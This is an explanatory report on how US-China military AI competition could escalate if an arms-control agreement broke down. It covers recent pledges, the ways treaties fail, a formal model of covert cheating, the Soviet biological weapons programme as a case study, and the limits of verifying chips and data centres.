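# How military AI competition between the United States and China could escalate after an arms-control agreement breaks down

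## What the United States and China have agreed on military AI, and what a breakdown would be

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, buy or use. The United States and China are its two largest developers, and their armed forces prepare for a possible war with each other, above all over Taiwan. Since 2024 their leaders have made a handful of pledges about military AI, mostly that people should make the gravest military decisions. No verified treaty between the two countries limits it. A breakdown could therefore involve the existing pledges, which are weak, or a stronger agreement that the two countries might sign in the future.

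### What an agreement could limit

Military AI includes very different technologies. Target recognition software scans satellite images or drone video and marks objects that look like targets, such as missile launchers, so that analysts don't have to watch every frame. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets after launch without further human orders. A simple example is Israel's Harpy, a drone in use since the 1990s that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. China bought some. Military AI also includes planning and command systems, such as a language model that reads incoming reports and recommends which units should strike which targets, and in what order.

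States can limit the use, deployment or development of such systems. A limit on use forbids some ways of using a weapon but lets states own it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but its parties went on making and storing gas. A limit on deployment restricts what forces may field, how much of it, or where. A limit on development restricts work in laboratories and factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans states from developing or producing germ weapons.

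A limit on the use of military AI might require a person to approve every attack on a crewed ship. A limit on deployment might keep autonomous attack drones out of the Taiwan Strait. A limit on development might cap the compute (computing power, mainly from specialised chips) used to train a model for battle management.

Whether an agreement limits use or development strongly affects how it can break. A state can abandon a limit on use in an afternoon, even after honouring it for ten years, because it already has everything it needs and may only have to change a software setting. Under a limit on development, it would first have to build the forbidden system, which takes time and leaves traces. Every US-China pledge so far that concerns military decisions is a limit on use.

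### The pledges of 2024 and 2026

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this pledge in nearly the same words, along with a vaguer sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The pledge remains their clearest agreement on military AI, but it covers only the decision to launch. It leaves out the software that warns of an incoming attack and the software that draws up a leader's options, so a president could order a strike because of a machine's false alarm without breaking the pledge.

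Under Donald Trump, the United States and China adopted the phrase "strategic stability" for their relationship at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington was promoting a package of deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. A similar difference has since emerged over AI.

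In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the agreement, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it as item seven. The two accounts match closely in substance, but the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while Xinhua's list, published the next day, still uses "AI".

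Neither government has explained much about how the channel would work. Stan points out that the White House left "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. Nearly two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The best clue to what the United States intends is that its negotiators had proposed, before the summit, an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Those could include a malfunctioning weapon or a commercial model that helps someone break into a power grid.

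The AI dialogue has run through economic channels. China's commerce ministry described the first session, held in September, as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Military matters ran on a separate track. The two armed forces had yet to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but agreed in September to do so "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the Chinese statement gave few details and the summit produced few breakthroughs. It also quoted a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the new working-level mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable. Wang may be right, but crisis channels between rivals have a mixed record.

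On November 10, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Others in the administration stressed the dialogue's limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had written in September that it must not drift toward global governance.

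The third pledge, and the one that bears most directly on conventional war, is also the hardest to pin down. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The fullest account is a Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and in it Bessent describes the understanding in three ways that do not amount to the same rule:

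- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Suppose a commander approves an operation against an enemy fleet, and a swarm of drones then selects and attacks ships without further orders. This looks like a violation under the first wording, because each choice of target is a military decision. It is clearly allowed under the third, because a human launched the operation. The second could go either way, depending on whether sinking one ship counts as a major action. Human control here means requiring a person to take specified military decisions, but the wordings don't specify which ones. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers a person who only watches a screen and could object.

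Beijing's account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". He is speaking about AI in general, and the report does not mention military decisions or say that the two leaders agreed on human control. Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, judging by the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). One plausible reading is that Xi repeated a standing line, Trump assented, and Bessent described the exchange as an agreement on military AI. Another is that the leaders did discuss weapons and Beijing chose not to publicise it. The public evidence does not show which reading is correct.

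Trump used the Shenzhen trip to reject global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent insisted that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

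None of the three pledges is legally binding. A fact sheet or meeting summary is one government's own account, which nobody ratifies and a later leader can drop without notice. The leaders also didn't provide for verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Pledges of this kind would probably be hard to verify anyway, because a drone that waits for a human order looks much the same from the outside as one that doesn't.

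| Pledge | Written? | Binding? | Verified? | Same terms in Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Yes, in each government's summary of the meeting | No | No | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in a White House fact sheet and a list from Xinhua | No | No | Nearly; "AI" instead of "super intelligence" |
| Humans involved in major military actions (November 2026) | Known from Bessent's spoken remarks | No | No | No; Xinhua has only Xi's general remark on human control |

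Both countries have also avoided wider commitments. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and proper testing. Reuters reported that the United States and China declined to endorse it, even though it was not binding.

At the United Nations, governments had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years without starting work on rules. In November 2026 they gave the talks a new mandate to start that work, as The Science Diplomat reported, but left open whether the result will be binding. China's position in the talks shows why the difference between use and development matters. In 2018 its delegation said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but made clear that the ban would not cover developing them. In a later paper China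 defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. Under that definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody can switch it off once it has started.

As of December 5, 2026, the Shenzhen understanding is the most recent one Trump and Xi have reached on military AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two militaries are building

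The United States has made the most progress in software that finds targets. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone video, has grown into the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar tracks and other feeds on one map, marks possible targets and helps officers assign weapons to them. Progress on drones has been slower. The Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was meant to field several thousand cheap autonomous craft within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. Since 2025 the Air Force has been flying two prototype uncrewed jets, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, intended to fight alongside piloted aircraft. A Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026 adds projects for drone swarms and for AI agents that help plan and manage battles. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, calls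 for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

China's armed forces call their goal "intelligentised" warfare, a term in official use since at least the 2019 defence white paper. They publish less than the Pentagon does, so outsiders rely on parades, state television and purchasing records. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army showed uncrewed combat jets and very large uncrewed submarines. Earlier that year, the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can drive itself on combat-support tasks. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), the Georgetown University researchers McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that private firms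 and civilian universities were winning work alongside the old state arms companies. All this is decent evidence of what China's forces want but much weaker evidence of what works or what they have in service, which leaves American planners room to assume the worst.

As far as the public wording goes, the three pledges permit all of these programmes.

### How an agreement can fail

If the two governments signed a firmer agreement, such as a ban on fielding certain autonomous weapons, it could end in several ways, and history has examples of each.

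- **Secret violation.** A state stays in the agreement and runs a covert programme, meaning development or deployment that the agreement forbids and that the state hides from the other parties. The Soviet Union did this on a huge scale with germ weapons after joining the 1972 convention.
- **Open violation.** A state breaks the limits in public without leaving. From 2019 Iran announced one step after another past the enrichment limits of its 2015 nuclear deal, arguing that the American exit from the deal entitled it to do so.
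- **Suspension.** A party stops carrying out some or all of its duties and keeps open the possibility of resuming them. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023. On-site inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and had never resumed. Moscow now also stopped sending the data on its forces that the treaty required, though it said it would respect the numerical limits.
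- **Withdrawal.** A party leaves, usually after a notice period. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
- **Expiry.** The agreed term runs out with no successor in place, which is how New START ended on February 5, 2026.
- **Quiet neglect.** Nobody renounces anything, and the meetings stop. American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and neither government ever announced a second.

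These endings differ mainly in what the other side knows and when. After a withdrawal with notice, both countries can start preparing on the same day. During a secret violation, one country keeps to the limits while the other builds, and the longer this lasts, the worse the discovery will be. A secret violation can also lead to breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability, at a time the violator chooses.

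One kind of ending can also lead to another. The United States accused Russia of secretly testing and fielding a banned missile, suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty over it in February 2019, and withdrew that August. Between the alleged violation and the withdrawal was a compliance dispute, a disagreement over whether a party has broken the agreement. A false accusation can end an agreement as readily as a true one if the accuser believes it.

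The existing pledges could hardly fail in most of these ways, because they have no expiry date or withdrawal clause and forbid no programme that a state would have to hide. Neglect is probably the most likely way for the dialogue and the channel to end. The more dangerous possibility for the Shenzhen understanding is a dispute during a crisis over what it means. If Chinese drones chose and disabled ships during a blockade that a Chinese admiral had ordered, Washington could call it a breach of what Xi agreed to. Beijing could answer that it never published any such commitment, and the public record would give that answer some support.

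### The security dilemma

An agreement is worth having, and its loss is dangerous, partly because of the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond, even if neither wants a fight.

In the western Pacific, the United States might station autonomous drones within reach of Taiwan to stop an invasion fleet. Chinese planners would notice that the same drones, with different software, could hunt missile launchers on the mainland. Unable to inspect the software, they would plan for that use and field their own drone swarms and faster command systems. American planners would read this as preparation for an attack and speed up in turn. Both sides would have spent a great deal, and each would have less time to think in a crisis.

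Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If the weapons can be told apart, a state can arm itself without alarming its neighbour. Jervis thought the situation "doubly dangerous" when they can't be and attack has the advantage. Offensive and defensive military AI are hard to tell apart because much of what a system can do depends on code that outsiders never see. Whether military AI makes attack easier than defence is still an open question. Cheap drones in Ukraine have often helped defenders hold ground, but a war at sea around an island may reward whoever strikes first.

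A serious objection to relying too heavily on the security dilemma is that it describes states that mainly want to be safe. If one state wants to change borders by force, its rival is right to be afraid, and restraint would be a mistake. Taiwan does not fit either case neatly. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, which gives American planners good reason to prepare. Chinese leaders see American arms around Taiwan as support for a permanent separation. How much of the competition comes from fear and how much from a real conflict of aims is probably the deepest disagreement in the subject, because the answer determines whether responding in kind to a suspected violation would deter the other side or provoke it.

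### What can count as evidence

The United States and China have never had a verified treaty on military AI, so no one has observed the collapse of one. The available evidence is indirect and varies considerably in strength.

Of the available evidence, only historical cases involve real governments with their survival at stake. They are a less reliable guide to military AI because inspectors can count warships and missiles, whereas a state can copy a trained model onto a disk. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison. Formal models, which use mathematics to work out when a rational state would cheat or retaliate, can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not whether Washington or Beijing meets them.

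Technical tests can establish narrower claims quite firmly, such as whether a given method detects a given kind of computing. Simulations include war games with human players and, more recently, with language models playing national leaders. Researchers can observe and repeat the behaviour in these games, though the human players know that nobody will die. Scenarios, which are written accounts of how events might unfold, are the weakest proof. A good scenario can expose a path that planners had overlooked, but a convincing story about a drone incident turning into a war doesn't show how likely that war is.

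## Why a state would break the rules in secret

A state that secretly builds what its rival has agreed not to build can gain an advantage without an arms race. If the rival finds out, the agreement will probably collapse and the race will begin. Whether cheating makes sense depends on the size of the advantage, the chance of discovery and how much the government cares about the long term. A simple formal model can combine these factors to estimate roughly how reliable detection must be for compliance to be the better choice, though it can't predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

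### How good detection has to be

Suppose two states have agreed to limit some kind of military AI. While both comply, each gets a benefit of R points a year. A state that cheats unnoticed gets T, which is higher than R. In any year, its rival catches it with probability p. If the state is caught, the agreement ends the next year, and from then on the state gets only P a year, which is less than R. Governments care less about the future than about the present, so the state values next year's points at a fraction δ of this year's. With δ = 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine now.

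A state that always complies earns R now, δR next year, δ²R the year after, and so on for ever, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). Let V be the value of cheating for as long as the rival fails to notice. The state earns T this year. After that, with probability 1 − p, nobody has noticed and its position is worth V again. With probability p it earns P for ever. So

V = T + δ[(1 − p)V + pP / (1 − δ)]

Compliance pays when R / (1 − δ) is at least as large as V. Solving for p gives the lowest detection rate at which that holds:

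p* = (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

Here T − R is the yearly gain from cheating, and R − P is the yearly loss once the agreement has gone.

If δ = 0.9, R = 3, P = 1 and cheating earns 5 a year, then p*, the lowest yearly chance of detection that deters cheating, is (0.1 × 2) / (0.9 × 2), or about 11 percent. Monitors could miss the violation in eight years out of nine and still deter it. If cheating earns 9, p* rises to 33 percent. Detection therefore has to be better when the gain from cheating is larger. This is a problem for military AI, because the systems most worth limiting are the ones that might decide a battle, and so the ones where cheating could gain the most.

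The other numbers matter as much as the prize does. The table gives the detection rate that compliance requires under a few changes.

| Case | Modest prize (T = 5) | Large prize (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11% | 33% |
| The agreement is worth less to the state (R = 2) | 33% | 78% |
| The government is less patient (δ = 0.7) | 43% | No rate is high enough |
| The rival wrongly accuses an honest state in 5% of years, ending the agreement | 21% | 53% |

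A state that thinks an agreement locks it into second place would value the agreement less. Deterring it from cheating for a modest gain would therefore take as high a chance of detection as deterring a state that valued the agreement more from cheating for a large one. If the government is impatient and the gain is large, even certain detection would not deter it, because it would have a year's advantage before its rival reacted. False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply, since a state that complies may lose the agreement anyway.

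The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model also omits things that matter a great deal for AI. It treats the advantage as ending on discovery, but a state that has trained a forbidden AI system still has it afterwards and enters the new race ahead. It also makes punishment automatic after discovery, although real governments hesitate. Finally, it assumes that the rival is complying and that the state is a single decision-maker who knows what its own people are doing.

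### Suspicion, disobedience and cover

If a rival is already cheating, a state that complies gets the worst result, because it restrains itself and gets nothing in return. A government that suspects this may start a covert programme as insurance, even if it doesn't want an advantage. Two governments that would both prefer a working agreement can therefore each hide a programme only because each suspects the other of cheating. If either discovers the other's programme, that programme will look like aggression.

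A violation can also begin below the leadership, as it did in one small American case. In November 1969 Richard Nixon gave up US biological weapons, and on February 14, 1970, the White House extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Two days later someone at the CIA drafted a memorandum for its director titled "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents". The agency then kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom for five years. This was possible because only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project and they wrote almost nothing down, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of Senate hearings on the affair. The stock came to light in 1975, after the agency's director, William Colby, had told staff to report questionable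 past activities and an officer from outside the project did so. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* blamed middle-level officials who had deliberately ignored the president's order.

Similarly, an engineer or a field commander might keep a forbidden targeting mode in a drone's software after the defence ministry had told them to delete it, and the head of government could then sincerely deny the violation.

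Civilian technology makes denial even easier. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not mention research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* explains that scientists designing a vaccine and scientists designing a weapon may do the same experiments, and that the difference lies mostly in what their government intends. Nixon's order allowed research into "offensive aspects" where defence required it. Iraq went further and in 1988 fitted out a germ weapons factory at Al-Hakam with equipment from nominally civilian facilities, such as vaccine plants.

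An AI data centre would offer at least as much cover, because the chips that train a commercial chatbot can also train a model for battle management. The state could show visitors the whole building and lie only about its purpose.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Suspicion, disobedience and civilian cover all played a part in the largest known violation of an arms-control treaty, by the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. The country had worked on germ weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and this had set Soviet biology back a generation. One former weapons scientist claimed that the military command had considered closing the programme (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

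In July 1969 Britain presented a draft treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere, and that November Nixon gave up the American programme. Moscow opposed the British proposal at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet diplomats wrote the final text, dropping the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research. At the end of that year the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, and its programme became a violation when the treaty came into force in March 1975.

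Leitenberg and Zilinskas based their long history of the Soviet biological weapons programme partly on interviews with people who had worked in it. The Soviet files on the decision to start the programme are still closed, so any account of the motives rests on testimony and inference.

In their account the main advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West and saw that the armed forces would pay for it to catch up. Former colleagues attributed to him the remark, possibly apocryphal, that the Central Committee would not fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the committee a memorandum on genetic engineering for weapons, modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme. His ally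 in the General Staff was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ weapons, who needed a reason to keep the programme going. Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. A scientist who wanted laboratories and a general who wanted to save his department seem to have persuaded a leadership that paid little attention, which is very different from a state calmly comparing T with R.

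The new part of the programme was Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. At its height it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, according to Davis (1999) in *Nuclear blindness*. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The defence ministry's older facilities probably employed another 15,000 people. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Part of the difference is that Davis's 52 sites include workshops and garages. Davis estimated that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years, a small sum compared with the cost of nuclear weapons research.

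The Soviet Union deliberately kept much of this capacity idle. At least seven or eight plants could produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, so the country was secretly violating the treaty and also had the means for a much larger breakout. Its scientists worked on making bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and by 1990 they had fully tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but the stockpile still held only ordinary strains.

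Sources disagree about how far the weapons could reach. Davis claims that plague warheads for intercontinental missiles were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of them. He describes sprayers and bomblets for aircraft that could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg wrote later and had seen Central Committee papers, so his account is probably more reliable.

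Soviet leaders' beliefs about the United States are harder to establish. Davis writes that they could not imagine the United States being foolish enough to give up its germ weapons, and therefore regarded the convention as worthless. All the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings about a continuing American programme. When the Soviet health minister toured former US germ weapons buildings in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

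The United States had encouraged these suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent kept telling Moscow that a covert programme existed. The White House's National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not cause the Soviet violation. The Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they begin in 1986 and so are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

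Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence had seen enough raw reporting to know that the American programme was over. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects. Most likely, many scientists and middle-ranking officers sincerely believed that the Americans still had a programme, and some of their superiors found that belief useful.

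Signs of the violation appeared as early as 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and that year a senior British policy official still called the biological threat "nebulous". Firm evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in March 1990, then raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, often through presidents and prime ministers. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed, while his own military officials were lying to him and the Politburo.

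In January 1991 a British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat sites. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme. He promised to abolish the programme but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

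The United States did not resume making germ weapons after Sverdlovsk or the defection, but it did spend more on research. Shulman (1986), in *Military Spending Spurs Interest In Research on Biological Weapons*, reported that the Pentagon's budget for this research had risen from $14.9 million at the start of the Reagan presidency to a planned $73.2 million for 1987, amid debate over the nature of the work. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War*, a policy paper from the 1980s, cited suspected Soviet violations in support of modernising America's chemical weapons. But American officials had decided in 1969 that germ weapons had little military use, and they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Davis thinks they were wrong about the weapons' military use, because the American programme had produced usable ones. Few American officers today would call military AI useless, so this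 reason for restraint may well not apply to AI.

The convention had been in force for fourteen years when Pasechnik defected. A single case can't establish a detection rate, but one discovery in fourteen years would be about 7 percent a year, less than the model requires even for a modest prize. The Soviet Union also escaped the punishment assumed in the model, since the convention survived and the United States did not start a new germ weapons programme. Earlier detection might have changed little unless the punishment had also been harsher.

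### Two readings of Beijing and Washington

Some American analysts expect China to do what the Soviet Union did. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". The National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia, published the paper, but the views are Dodge and Hochberg's own. They argue that American companies would mostly obey the rules because American courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China would gain from any rule that slowed the leader down, because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware that runs them.

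They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same AI system can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. (According to their own note, the AI system Claude largely wrote the section containing this example.) They want Washington to refuse such agreements and unilaterally deny China chips and chipmaking tools. In the terms of the model, they think China would have a large prize to gain from cheating and almost no risk of discovery, while the United States could not cheat even if it wanted to.

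Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western governments expect rules and transparency to produce trust over time, whereas in China's security culture trust is more often a precondition for cooperation. In this view, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology without trust looks riskier than no cooperation at all. Xiao also reports a widespread belief in China that American talk of AI security conceals an intention to contain the country's development.

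Three months later, Xiao and other Chinese academics returned to the subject in a collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It describes how Washington has come to frame export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as matters of national security. One contributor, Sun Chenghao, doubts that either side will accept much transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces in the near term. Another, Qi Haotian of Peking University, doubts that either will hold back in military AI. Qi also rejects the version of the security dilemma in which both sides only want to be safe. He thinks both want to use the technology to change the balance in their own favour. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar claim, but only about China.

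The obvious weakness of the Chinese argument is that verification exists for states that don't trust each other. If trust has to come first, inspections may never begin, which would suit a government with something to hide. Xiao does, however, propose starting exchanges on AI accidents and setting up crisis channels before trust is established. The export controls are also better evidence of rivalry than of bad faith, because Washington imposed them openly and broke no agreement with China by doing so. They could still affect Chinese compliance. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States will hold their industry back whatever they sign, an agreement is worth less to them, and the table shows how quickly that raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating.

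### What the two compliance records show

Neither country's record fits the other side's description very well. Most of what Dodge and Hochberg say about China's conduct concerns trade agreements. They argue that China accepts the benefits of these agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also point to Chinese buyers who obtain restricted American chips through middlemen or cloud services, which breaks American rules but not a promise made by China.

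China's record on security promises is mixed. In the early 1990s the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, some of them after Beijing had promised to follow international guidelines on such exports. In 2015 Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise the artificial islands it was building in the South China Sea, and within three years there were reports of missiles on them. But China has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

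The accusations most like the Soviet case are also the hardest to judge. US officials have raised concerns about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Washington Times (2022) reported that two former State Department officials, Thomas DiNanno and Paula DeSutter, had accused the Biden administration of playing down Chinese violations. The Chinese embassy replied that China strictly met its obligations and asked about American "bio-military activities". In February 2026 DiNanno, by then under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which Beijing denied.

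American accusations of this kind should be taken seriously but not automatically believed. As *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out, the US government accused country after country of running offensive biological weapons programmes without publishing its evidence. In 2002 Under Secretary of State John Bolton said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive effort. Two years later he repeated the charge but conceded that the intelligence behind it was "problematic".

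China's behaviour in AI diplomacy also casts doubt on the claim that it would sign an agreement in order to cheat. A government that planned to cheat should be eager to sign strict rules, since it wouldn't intend to keep them. China has instead stayed out of even the non-binding A Coruña declaration and defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. So far it has preferred loose rules that it could keep without giving anything up. It might still cheat secretly on a stricter agreement, but this record isn't evidence that it would.

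The United States has more often departed from its commitments openly than violated them in secret. It left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. It missed its 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons and finished in 2023, with inspectors watching. The American promise that Beijing brings up most often is from a 1982 joint communiqué, in which Washington said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. The United States has continued to sell arms to Taiwan, which Chinese officials see as a broken commitment. American officials reply that the promise depended on a peaceful Chinese approach to the island, a condition they believe China has not met.

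Dodge and Hochberg also write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while Cold War agreements were in effect. The toxin still in the CIA's storeroom in spring 1975, after the convention had come into force, is a small counterexample. But they are right that the two political systems differ in how violations are exposed. One CIA officer answered the director's request, and within months senators were questioning the agency in public. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it stayed hidden until one of its directors fled abroad. China today has no free press or independent legislature to do what the Senate did in 1975. American leaders would therefore have to plan for a Chinese violation that might continue for many years before anyone exposed it.

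## What verification can and cannot show

How long a covert AI programme could stay hidden depends on the traces it leaves. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and a foreign government has a fair chance of finding them through the buildings and electricity they need. It is harder to work out what the chips are computing, harder still to establish what a finished model can do, and hardest to establish how an army uses it. Researchers have made real progress on verification since 2025, but nearly all of it concerns the chips and their workload, while the pledges Washington and Beijing have made concern how armies use AI.

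### Chips and the buildings that house them

A state can search for its rival's data centres without the rival's cooperation by using national technical means, which are its own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. Success depends mostly on the size of the data centre, which researchers measure in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different kinds of chips into a number of Nvidia H100 processors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what an outside observer could recognise at each size.

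| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite images reliably identify data centres only at the largest of these sizes. One cited image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better than researchers using public images.

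Company records can help trace chips where images don't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. It attributed another 1.12 million chips to China without tying them to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further investigation would account for much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unexplained.

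That million is a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. The real limit is probably lower, because a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Their more useful judgement is that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to conceal them, although sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

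Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Under the assumptions in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about five months for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly fifty times the computation that outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

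The chips could also be spread across data centres in different cities, which can train a model together by exchanging updates. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. They argue that a government set on cheating could afford this even if splitting the work made it 30 percent more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

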